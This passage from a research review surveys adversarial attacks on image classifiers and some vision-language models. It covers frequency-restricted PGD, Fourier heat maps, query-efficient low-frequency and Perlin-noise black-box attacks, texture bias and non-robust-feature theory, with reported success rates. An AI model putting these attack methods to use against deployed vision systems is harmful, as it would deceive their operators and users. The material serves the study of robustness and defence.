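Sharma and colleagues attribute this to image size, since a picture 32 pixels wide has little room for a varied spectrum. Another possible reason is that the mask restricts the attack without redirecting it, since the earlier measurements show that unconstrained PGD against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model already concentrates on low frequencies. Low frequencies are still useful to the attacker here, because a quarter of the coefficients gave a success rate only eight points below the full set.

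### Why the low band helped only against defended models

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, offer an explanation based on gradients. They prove that the gradient of the loss with respect to an image's Fourier coefficients is simply the Fourier transform of its gradient with respect to the pixels. This holds because the transform, suitably scaled, preserves lengths and angles. If $F(u,v)$ is the transformed gradient, the model's sensitivity at distance $k$ from zero frequency is that ring's share of the total power:

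$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k} |F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1} |F(u,v)|^2}.$$

On average over 1,000 validation images, adversarially trained ImageNet models were most sensitive to low frequencies, while normally trained models were sensitive to a wide range, with a peak in the middle. PGD follows the gradient, so its perturbations have a frequency spectrum similar to that of the model's sensitivity. When Krishnamachari and colleagues added a training penalty that shifted a model's sensitivity to the middle band, the perturbations against it shifted there too.

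They conclude that normally trained models are less vulnerable to low-frequency attacks. Sharma and colleagues, however, found that the low-frequency attack did about equally well against NASNet and the adversarially trained model, while the unconstrained attack did much better against NASNet. Since $P_k$ is a share, it cannot show which of two models is more sensitive to low frequencies in absolute terms. It does explain why the mask weakens an attack more against a normally trained model, which has more weaknesses outside the low band that the masked attack cannot exploit.

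### Adding one wave at a time

A cruder test needs no gradients. Yin and colleagues added a single wave to each image and recorded how often the model then made a mistake:

$$\tilde{x}_{i,j} = x + r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

$U_{i,j}$ is the wave at frequency $(i,j)$, scaled to an l2 length of 1. The number $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. Plotting the error rate at every frequency gives a Fourier heat map.

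On CIFAR-10, with $v = 4$ and 1,000 test images, the normally trained model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies and slightly increased them at the lowest. When Yin and colleagues used random noise confined to the three lowest frequencies in each direction, the normally trained model's error rate was also lower, at less than half that of the adversarially trained model. On ImageNet, with $v = 15.7$, a normally trained model was again sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

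These waves are much larger than ordinary adversarial perturbations. An l2 norm of 4 is eight times the usual budget on CIFAR-10. At a norm of 24, some single waves cut ImageNet accuracy below 10%, while the pictures remained recognisable. At 15.7, some still cut it below 30%, but an attacker would need to query the model to find them.

Yin and colleagues argued that if unoptimised waves of nearly every frequency cause errors, an attacker who deliberately searches the low frequencies should easily find errors there. They therefore did not expect JPEG, or any other method that removes high frequencies, to withstand a worst-case attack. The heat maps don't fully support this argument, because the normal model was most resistant at the lowest frequencies, which these methods preserve best. Sharma's attacks provide most of the missing evidence for ImageNet.

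Heat maps also vary with the dataset. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test on SVHN, a set of house-number photos the same size as CIFAR-10's images. The SVHN model was sensitive to low frequencies but not to high ones, whereas the paper's CIFAR-10 model was sensitive to both. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applied a similar test to two InternVL3 chatbots, scaling the noise in each band to change the pixels by the same amount. Noise did the most harm at the frequencies where the models were best at detecting patterns.

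### Frequency-limited PGD and the sign step

Maiya and colleagues built a version of PGD that masks the gradient before each step. If $g$ is the part of the gradient inside the band, the step is

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g) \quad\text{for l-infinity,}\qquad \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2} \quad\text{for l2.}$$

The l2 step stays inside the band because it multiplies the whole gradient by one number, but the l-infinity step puts some energy outside it because taking the sign removes the intermediate values of a pure wave. In the square-wave example above, energy leaked to higher frequencies. With more than one wave, it can also leak to lower ones. Suppose the gradient contains two equally strong waves, at 40 and 70 cycles across the image. After the sign function, about two thirds of the energy is at those two frequencies, and about 4% is at $2 \times 40 - 70 = 10$ cycles, where the gradient had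 none.

The sign step can bring back frequencies that the filter removed, so an l-infinity attack labeled high-frequency may contain some low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues kept the sign step so that their method would work with AutoAttack. Filtering again after the sign step removes the low frequencies but can push some pixels over the perturbation budget, and clipping those pixels brings back a little low-frequency energy.

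Maiya and colleagues used the method to attack one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the normally trained model and low-frequency attacks against the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, the relative strength of attacks at different frequencies followed the same trend for both kinds of model, and adversarial training increased robustness across the spectrum. This fits poorly with Sharma's conclusion that adversarial training on ImageNet protects mainly outside the low frequencies, but the experiments differed in ways that could matter. Maiya used a budget of 4/255, a quarter of Sharma's smallest. Maiya also trained on perturbations made against the model itself, while Sharma's target was trained partly on perturbations made against other models.

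Bernhard and colleagues conclude that perturbations are inefficient when they use only high frequencies, which seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 result. They trained models on images that kept only high frequencies, attacked those models, and tested whether the perturbations transferred to a normal model. On CIFAR-10, SVHN and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the perturbations transferred worse as the band narrowed. But a model trained only on fine detail may learn different features from a normal one, and that alone would weaken transfer. Maiya's attack used the target's own gradients, so it is a better test of whether high frequencies can be enough to fool a model.

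The choice of band makes little difference for at least one recent chatbot. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran PGD at 8/255 on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images. The attack succeeded on 81.25% of 400 multiple-choice questions with all frequencies allowed, 79% with only low frequencies and 82.25% with only high ones. With that many questions, a gap of about three points could easily be chance.

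The attacks' high success rates are partly due to the model's general instability. Wani and colleagues also added random noise confined to low or high frequencies, and this changed about half of the answers. That is surprisingly many, since shifting or rotating the images changed only 6% to 12% in their other tests. The experiment shows that neither band is necessary for an attack on this model, but it is less informative about how much the optimisation contributed in each band.

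Architecture may also affect which restricted attacks work. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) compared attacks on pixels with attacks on selected parts of the spectrum. They found that transformers rely more than convolutional networks on phase and low frequencies, which can make them more vulnerable to attacks on those components.

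### Training without a band, or against attacks in it

A model might be vulnerable at some frequencies because it relies on them for ordinary classification. To test this, Maiya and colleagues removed frequencies from training images at random. They divided the frequencies, numbered 0 to 63, into four equal bands and trained 36 models per dataset, one for each combination of a band and one of nine drop rates. They then tested the models on complete images.

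Dropping 90% of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Dropping a very high share of the highest band had little or no effect on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. This supports the view that ImageNet models depend more on low frequencies. If they were only more fragile because they must tell 1,000 classes apart, dropping the highest band should have hurt them too. The experiment measured ordinary accuracy, not resistance to attack.

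To test resistance directly, Maiya and colleagues adversarially trained models on perturbations confined to one of the four bands, then trained 64 more models per dataset, each on perturbations at a single frequency. Every model resisted attacks at the frequencies it had trained on. Models trained on middle or high frequencies also resisted attacks over a fairly broad range, while those trained on low frequencies generalised less.

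Sharma and colleagues left open why the defended ImageNet models were weak at low frequencies. Robustness there might be inherently hard to learn, or training might seldom have included such perturbations. Maiya's models learned to resist low-frequency attacks, which favours the second explanation, at least at small budgets. The fog-like noise that Yin and colleagues used in training had no such benefit, but it was random, whereas Maiya's group optimised the perturbations against the model.

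Maiya and colleagues also varied how much of the training perturbation came from each half of the spectrum:

$$\delta = \lambda\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{\text{low}}) + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{\text{high}}).$$

On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, increasing $\lambda$ improved robustness but lowered accuracy on clean images. The improvement had a limit, and on ImageNet robustness collapsed at $\lambda = 0.9$. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose briefly and then fell steeply. Maiya and colleagues attribute both declines to neglecting higher frequencies that still matter to the model. The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness therefore depends partly on which frequencies are attacked during training.

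Training a model to rely on low frequencies has even more variable success. Bernhard and colleagues penalized models during training when their scores differed between an image and its low-pass filtered copy. Against PGD at a budget of 0.03, about 8/255, the best such model kept 41% accuracy on SVHN, but the method gave no robustness on CIFAR-10. SVHN models already use mostly low-frequency information, whereas CIFAR-10 models use the whole spectrum. The result agrees with the modest gains Shao and colleagues obtained on ImageNet.

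### Searching low frequencies without gradients

An attacker who can only send images to a model and read its answers has no gradient to follow, so the attacker tries random changes and keeps the useful ones. This works better when more of the possible changes are damaging. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, added random noise of fixed length to ImageNet images and found that it fooled a normally trained ResNet-50 far more often when it contained only low frequencies. The noise was most effective when it was limited to the lowest eighth of the frequencies on each axis, or 1/64 of the coefficients.

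They then restricted two existing attacks to low frequencies. The boundary attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original in random steps, checking that the model's answer stays wrong. With low-frequency steps, the median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128. The median fell from 22,389 to 12,444 for an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's scores and aims for a particular wrong answer.

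This is consistent with Sharma's finding that the low band gives no advantage against undefended models, because Sharma's attackers had gradients. When Guo and colleagues gave their own attacker gradients, restricting it to the low band made the attack less effective. With 1/64 of the coefficients, the Carlini–Wagner attack still succeeded on every image, but its perturbations had about two and a half times the mean squared error of the unrestricted attack. With 1/1,024 of the coefficients, its success rate fell to 56%.

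Guo and colleagues also ran the boundary attack against JPEG compression at quality 75 and against a reduction in colour depth to 3 bits. The original attack made no progress, while the low-frequency version reduced the average squared error to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries. The attacker did not need to know which transformation was in place, but every query passed through it, so the search adjusted to the transformation and the model together. This is a harder test than an attack computed without the transformation.

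Later query-based attacks also sample low-frequency perturbations. *QEBA* (2020) does so on the grounds that low frequencies hold most of an image's critical information, including information about the gradient. In *GSBA$^K$* (2025), this can reduce the search space for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels from 150,528 dimensions to 9,408.

### Whether people can see low-frequency perturbations

Low-frequency attacks are less of a threat if people can easily see the perturbations. Sharma and colleagues found that people could easily see them at a budget of 16/255 when the mask kept 128 by 128 coefficients or fewer, although a perturbed picture of a standing woman was still recognizable as one. Unconstrained perturbations remained imperceptible at the same budget. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes low-frequency perturbations as easy to see even when their norm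 is small. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) left low frequencies out of its attacks for this reason.

Maiya and colleagues disagree, reporting that low-frequency perturbations are imperceptible on the larger datasets. On those datasets they usually let each pixel change by at most 4/255, a quarter of the limit in Sharma's examples, so both groups could be right about their own images.

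The perturbation budget may not explain the whole disagreement. Guo and colleagues also call their low-frequency changes imperceptible, and counted an attack as successful once its mean squared error fell below 0.001. That allows a typical change of about 8/255 per pixel, close to the range where Sharma saw patches of colour. Sharma, Maiya and Guo all relied on example images, without controlled tests on observers, so their thresholds for calling a change imperceptible may differ.

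Low-frequency changes may be easier to see than high-frequency ones at the same l-infinity budget, because people are most sensitive to contrast at a few cycles per degree of visual angle. If a picture spans 10 degrees, a pattern with 30 cycles across it is close to that peak, while one with 140 cycles needs several times the contrast to be seen. These figures depend on viewing distance and on the picture, since a faint smooth blotch is easier to see against a clear sky than among leaves. Sharma's comparison uses the same budget for every band, but an attacker who must also stay unnoticed may need a smaller one in the low band.

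## Evidence that perturbations resemble textures

Two perturbations with the same frequency spectrum can look different if their waves line up differently. Many of the patterns that fool image classifiers look like stripes, spots or dense grain. People who call perturbations textures may mean that classifiers rely on texture, that perturbations look like textures, or that a texture made without access to the classifier can fool it. These claims need separate evidence. For example, a classifier that relied on texture could still be fooled by a perturbation that looks like static, and a perturbation could look like a texture for reasons unrelated to how the classifier recognises objects.

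### Whether classifiers rely on texture

The best-known evidence comes from pictures with contradictory cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 of them in 16 categories. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture in the local patterns of another. All four networks in the experiment had classified the original objects and textures correctly, so a wrong answer could not come from an unfamiliar original. The score was

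$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ counts the answers that named the object's category and $n_{\text{texture}}$ those that named the texture's. All other answers drop out. People scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. The other three convolutional networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

The preference for texture came from the training data more than from the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and a ResNet-50 trained on the result had a shape bias of 81%. Ordinary photographs also contain a lot of class information at a very small scale. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet pictures, but only 10% of the repainted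 ones.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. They point out that the transferred textures also carried colour and pieces of contour. The textures covered the background as well as the object, which favours texture in any network that adds up evidence across the image. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

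Their own experiment weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, and 20 people took the same test as the networks. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the object's overall shape. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid also disrupted the shapes of the object's parts. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the intact ones.

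| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces even this dependence. However, suppression experiments measure how much a network depends on one feature when the others are intact, whereas cue-conflict experiments measure which feature determines the answer when two disagree. Suppose texture gives a network 3 points of evidence for "cat", shape gives it 2, and 1 point is enough for a correct answer. Texture would determine the answer in every conflict, but the network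 would still recognise the cat if either feature were removed.

The treatments behind the suppression figures also differed greatly in strength. At nearly the same settings, the bilateral filter left about half of the pictures' high-frequency energy and local variance, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% on a combined measure of shape. A stronger texture filter might have done more damage, but it would also have blurred the edges.

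Part of the disagreement is about where texture ends and shape begins. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so the pieces are about 75 pixels wide in the 3 by 3 shuffle and 37 in the 6 by 6. The basic ResNet-50 works on the larger pieces but fails on the smaller ones, which suggests that it uses structures between those sizes, larger than the grain of a surface but smaller than most outlines. Geirhos's definition of texture covers a picture of many bottles side by side, though each bottle has a shape. The type of image also matters, since Burgert's group found that models for aerial and satellite images depended on texture much more than models for ordinary photographs did.

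*Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) studied "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered photographs that models confidently misclassify, and reported that over 90% contained a texture that did not fit the true label. This result is hard to interpret because the method identifies a photograph's texture by finding which texture images produce the most similar output from the model. A photograph that the model mistakes for a honeycomb will therefore tend to count as having a honeycomb's texture. People chose the same texture as the method in 61% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. The study did not optimise any perturbations, so it provides evidence about what models rely on but not about what attacks look like.

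### What adversarial training changes

If perturbations work by exploiting texture, training on them should make a network rely less on texture. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, tested this with three architectures. On Geirhos's cue-conflict images, the adversarially trained networks chose shape about 67% of the time, compared with 25% for the normally trained ones.

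Burgert's objections to cue-conflict pictures apply here too, but other tests also suggest that adversarially trained networks rely less on texture and more on shape. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen took photographs that both the normal and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 classified correctly and shuffled their patches, which destroys shape but keeps local texture. The normal network then classified 58% correctly and the adversarially trained one 34%. On silhouettes, which have no texture, the normal network was correct 4% of the time and the adversarially trained one 22%. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) also found adversarially trained networks more sensitive to shuffling in most of its experiments.

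After adversarial training, more of the networks' hidden units responded to textures and colours, and fewer responded to whole objects. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that texture detectors can also help a network recognise shapes. They also found that the filters in the first layer were smoother and let less pixel noise through.

Smoother filters suggest another explanation, since a network that ignores fine detail will also miss fine texture. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that adversarially trained models are less sensitive to texture and rely more on low frequencies. In the same paper, a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted ImageNet pictures resisted PGD better than one trained on ordinary pictures alone, which is some evidence that relying less on texture makes a model harder to attack. But repainting also changes the frequencies in the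 training pictures, and Geirhos's group suspected that the paintings had added too many high frequencies.

### Universal perturbations and transferred textures

Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern $\delta$ that changes the model's answer on most images. Its fooling rate over $n$ images is

$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i+\delta)\neq\hat{y}(x_i)\big],$$

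where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and the bracket counts 1 when the answer changes. There is a plausible reason for such patterns to look like textures. The attacker cannot know where the object will be in the next picture, and a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a pattern that repeats across the whole frame has a good chance of working wherever the object is.

In *A Study for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Texture Recognition*, Deng and Karam (2020) computed universal perturbations for classifiers of materials, ground surfaces and other textures. They ran five attacks on four network designs and six datasets, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. On each dataset, the strongest combination of attack and network reached a fooling rate between 81.5% and 94.8%. But one attack averaged 33.5% on one dataset, and the weakest single result was 8.4%.

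Deng and Karam saw flat areas of colour, strong lines and dense textures in the perturbations, which they associated with low, middle and high frequencies respectively. "Texture" therefore describes only part of what they saw, and the patterns for the ground-surface dataset were mostly coloured spots and stripes. Deng and Karam judged the patterns by eye from brightened copies and did not measure texture statistics.

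The balance between frequencies seems flexible. In *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, Deng and Karam (2020) limited the perturbation separately in each of the 64 DCT bands, according to how easily people notice changes in that band, and relaxed the limits at high frequencies. Their perturbations were less visible than those of the earlier attacks and had similar or higher fooling rates on the same six datasets.

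An attacker can also build texture in deliberately. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, describe tAdv, an attack that gives a picture some of the texture of another picture from the target class. It passes both pictures through a pretrained network and computes a Gram matrix for each. In its simplest form the matrix is

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p f_i(p)\,f_j(p),$$

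where $f_i(p)$ is the response of feature $i$ at position $p$. The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix records which features occur together but not where. This is close to the definition of texture as statistics that repeat across a region. tAdv pairs features from neighbouring layers, which gave more natural pictures, and minimises

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{texture}} + \beta L_{\text{adv}}.$$

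The first term shrinks as the two Gram matrices become more alike, and the second shrinks as the classifier's output moves towards the target class. The main experiments used $\alpha = 250$ and $\beta = 0.001$.

tAdv made three classifiers give the chosen wrong answer for 98% to 99.8% of pictures. When people saw an altered picture beside its original for three seconds, they picked the altered one as the real photograph about 43% of the time, where 50% would mean that they could not tell.

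The texture attack, tAdv, also survived simple transformations better than ordinary attacks did, although Bhattad and colleagues had not designed it to. After JPEG compression at quality 75, 33% of the altered pictures still fooled ResNet-50, compared with 13% for an iterated gradient-sign attack and 12% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. After smoothing over 3 by 3 pixels, the figures were 39%, 22% and 15%. tAdv has no perturbation budget, and its changes are much larger than those of the other two attacks. Their size alone could explain why they survived, even under JPEG compression, which might have been expected to remove them because Bhattad's group describe them as high-frequency. The experiment shows that changing an image's texture is enough to fool a classifier, but it cannot show that an attacker free to choose any pattern would arrive at a texture.

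### Textures made without access to the model

Universal perturbations against ordinary ImageNet classifiers resemble procedural noise, the computer-generated patterns that graphics artists use to depict marble, clouds and wood. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González therefore tried the noise itself as an attack in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018). They used two kinds of noise, each with four adjustable parameters.

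Perlin noise starts from random slopes at the points of a grid. Smooth interpolation between them gives a cloudy pattern $S(x,y)$, to which the program can add finer layers. Co's group then passed the result through a sine function,

$$G(x,y) = \sin\big(2\pi\varphi\,S(x,y)\big),$$

which turns the clouds into winding bands. A larger $\varphi$ gives thinner bands. Gabor noise instead scatters many small striped patches at random points and adds them up.

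The researchers drew 1,000 Gabor noise patterns and 1,000 Perlin noise patterns at random and added them to 5,000 ImageNet pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. As a control, they used 10,000 patterns of random noise that moved every pixel value up or down by the full 16/255. Inception v3, one of the five classifiers tested, misclassified 22.3% of the clean pictures. The median random-noise pattern raised this to 27.0%, the median Gabor pattern to 49.1% and the median Perlin pattern to 57.7%. The most effective Perlin pattern raised it to 73.2%. Because the patterns were drawn at random, an attacker could use a typical one without querying the model.

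An attacker who can query the model can keep trying patterns until one works, so the next table shows the percentage of pictures that each classifier got wrong for at least one pattern of the given kind.

| Classifier | Perlin noise | Gabor noise | Random noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 98.3 | 97.7 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 55.7 | 25.9 |
| Inception v3 | 93.6 | 89.2 | 46.8 | 22.3 |
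| Inception-ResNet v2 | 87.0 | 81.1 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 79.4 | 72.7 | 37.5 | 20.1 |

Co and colleagues used Inception v3's scores to choose each new set of Perlin parameters. With a limit of 100 queries, they fooled the model on 91.6% of the pictures it had classified correctly, using an average of just 7 queries per success. Raising the limit to 1,000 increased the success rate by only about one percentage point, so a small share of pictures seems to resist Perlin patterns altogether.

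The random-noise control rules out the perturbation's size as the explanation, but not its frequency, because bands and stripes concentrate their energy at fewer frequencies than random noise does. Guo, Frank and Weinberger's low-frequency noise was also more effective than plain random noise, even though it had no texture.

Gabor noise worked better with wide stripes on all five classifiers, whereas Perlin noise worked better with thin bands on the four that had no adversarial training. This difference might mean that the kind of pattern matters as well as its frequency. It could also arise because the two generators cover different frequency ranges, if the classifiers are most vulnerable to intermediate frequencies.

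If a model processes the noise as a surface texture, its wrong answers should be objects with that texture, and sometimes they were. Of the pictures that one Gabor pattern caused a model to misclassify, 37.8% were labelled "window screen", and Perlin patterns often produced "brain coral". These cases were exceptions, since for about 90% of the Gabor patterns, the most common wrong answer applied to at most 9% of pictures. Co's group concluded that texture bias does not fully explain the attack, and that the patterns stimulate simple features in the early layers of the network. A share of 9% is still 90 times what an even spread over 1,000 classes would give, so some patterns may combine both effects.

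The noise also disrupted YOLO v3, a model that both locates and names objects. Three quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved its mean average precision, a standard score for detection. When the pictures contained people, the noise mainly caused the model to miss them. Co's group took this as further evidence against a pure texture explanation, since the model must also use spatial information.

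Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, used Perlin noise differently, to guide an attacker who sees only the model's top answer. They started the boundary attack from a picture of the target class. Drawing the attack's steps from Perlin noise instead of ordinary random noise raised its success rate against Inception v3 from 33% to 57% within 15,000 queries. Adding gradients from another model and a mask that concentrates changes where the target-class picture and the original differ raised it to 85%.

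In a simpler test for a 2018 competition, Brunner and colleagues dropped the boundary attack. They guessed perturbations at random and shrank them whenever one worked, with 1,000 queries per picture. Against the five best defended models, the median l2 length of the successful perturbations was 11.15 with ordinary random noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise. They attribute the gain to low frequencies and expected their patterns to be very similar to the low-frequency noise of Guo's group. Their Perlin noise also lacked the sine function that gives Co's version its bands. The results are good evidence that low frequencies help an attacker without gradients, but they add little to the evidence that perturbations resemble textures.

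### Separating texture from frequency

Texture and frequency are hard to separate because the usual methods of removing texture also remove high frequencies. In Burgert's measurements, the bilateral filter kept 49% of an image's high-frequency energy, a Gaussian blur kept 31% and a box blur kept 15%. Burgert's group also uses high-frequency energy as one of its two measures of texture. Image quilting, a defence that rebuilds an image from patches of clean images, is also likely to change both texture and frequency.

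Some experiments on pictures separate texture from frequency. Shuffling patches destroyed most of the shape in Burgert's photographs but left the measured high-frequency energy unchanged. Geirhos's network trained on repainted pictures preferred shape, but was more sensitive to blurring than the normal network, perhaps because it relied on sharp edges. Adversarially trained networks also prefer shape, but rely more on low frequencies. A network that prefers shape can therefore rely on either high or low frequencies.

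These experiments altered the pictures, not the perturbations. An obvious way to test a perturbation would be to scramble its phases, which keeps its spectrum and destroys its texture, and then see whether it still works. For an ordinary perturbation, this test would be misleading. With a Fourier transform scaled to preserve lengths, the effect of $\delta$ on a linear classifier with weights $w$ is

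$$w^\top\delta = \sum_k |\hat{w}_k|\,|\hat{\delta}_k|\cos\theta_k,$$

where $\hat{w}_k$ and $\hat{\delta}_k$ are the strengths of wave $k$ in the weights and the perturbation, and $\theta_k$ is the phase difference between them. The attacker lines up every wave so that all the terms have the same sign. Scrambling leaves the strengths alone but makes the angles random, so the terms mostly cancel and the attack fails. Yet a linear classifier only adds up weighted pixels and has no detectors for texture, so the failure would say nothing about texture.

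Procedural noise would allow a fairer test because its patterns work without such alignment. A researcher could compare a banded Perlin pattern with noise that has the same spectrum, and with a new texture that has the same statistics but different details. Lieber, Lee and colleagues used this kind of comparison with human observers. If the new texture fooled a classifier as often as the original pattern did, but the matched noise did not, texture would matter beyond its frequencies. Shuffling patches of the pattern would be a cruder test, because the seams between patches add high frequencies.

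None of these studies ran such a test on perturbations, so the texture claim is less well isolated than the frequency claim. For frequency, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker compared bands with equal numbers of coefficients under the same perturbation budget.

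## Mathematical explanations of the structure and of what filtering can remove

Gradient attacks build a perturbation out of the model's own sensitivities. Take a linear classifier that scores an image as $w^\top x + b$ and is right when the score is positive. The gradient of the score with respect to the image is $w$, so the most damaging perturbation of l2 length $\epsilon$ is

$$\delta = -\epsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}.$$

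This perturbation is a scaled-down copy of the weights with the sign reversed, so it has the same frequencies and visible patterns. A deep network has a different gradient at every image, but each small step of an attack still follows the local gradient. Explaining the structure of perturbations therefore means explaining why training makes a model more sensitive to some frequencies and patterns than to others. Researchers have looked for the reason in the training data and in the architecture.

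### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the problem to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst change in the allowed set $\Delta$:

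$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on unmodified images, but a small adversarial perturbation can make it misleading. Suppose every cat photograph in a dataset carried a faint stripe pattern of strength 2/255, and every dog photograph carried its negative. The pattern would predict the label perfectly, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model would learn the stripes as readily as ears and tails.

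Their main experiment tested whether perturbations contain such features. They picked a target class for each training image, perturbed the image until a normally trained model assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary images with correct labels. With randomly chosen targets, its accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on a restricted version of ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% after training on the original data.

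When targets are random, the perturbation might also add a little of the target's robust features, which could explain the result. To rule this out, Ilyas and colleagues used a fixed rule to assign each original class a target class. If the rule labels every cat "dog", a network that learns what cats visibly look like will misclassify the cats in the test set as dogs. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet, so the perturbations must have carried patterns that help classify real images.

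This does not show that every perturbation works this way. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples that another researcher built without useful features, and a network could learn nothing general from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the non-robust features are. It argues that if they are as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

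*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if it lets their directions overlap slightly. When two directions have an inner product of 0.1, activating one with strength 5 makes the other appear active with strength 0.5. An attacker can combine many of these small effects across layers. If this explanation is right, a perturbation's pattern would reflect which features overlap in the network, and it need not predict anything about real images.

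The effect of filtering also depends on whether fragile features are separate from the visible content. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a filter could not remove them without also removing part of the animal.

### From fragile features to frequencies

None of this identifies which frequencies the fragile features occupy. A simplified model by Ilyas and colleagues helps answer this, although they did not use it for this purpose. It has two classes, each a Gaussian distribution of images, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$. The most likely class for an image $x$ is the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so the classifier's weights are $w = \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The weights are large in directions where images of the same class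 vary little.

To apply this to frequencies, assume that the frequencies vary independently within each class, with variance $\sigma^2(f)$. The weight at each frequency is then

$$\hat{w}(f) = \frac{\hat{\mu}(f)}{\sigma^2(f)}.$$

If the variance falls as $1/f^2$, like the power of natural images, the weight is proportional to $f^2\hat{\mu}(f)$. The weights and perturbations then grow with frequency if the difference between the classes falls as $1/f$, but shrink with frequency if it falls as $1/f^3$. The theory is therefore consistent with Maiya and colleagues' finding that perturbations differ between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, since the datasets may differ in how much fine detail distinguishes their classes.

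The model also suggests why adversarial training moves perturbations to lower frequencies. For small enough l2 budgets, Ilyas and colleagues show that robust training keeps the true mean but replaces each variance $s$ with

$$s_r = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}},$$

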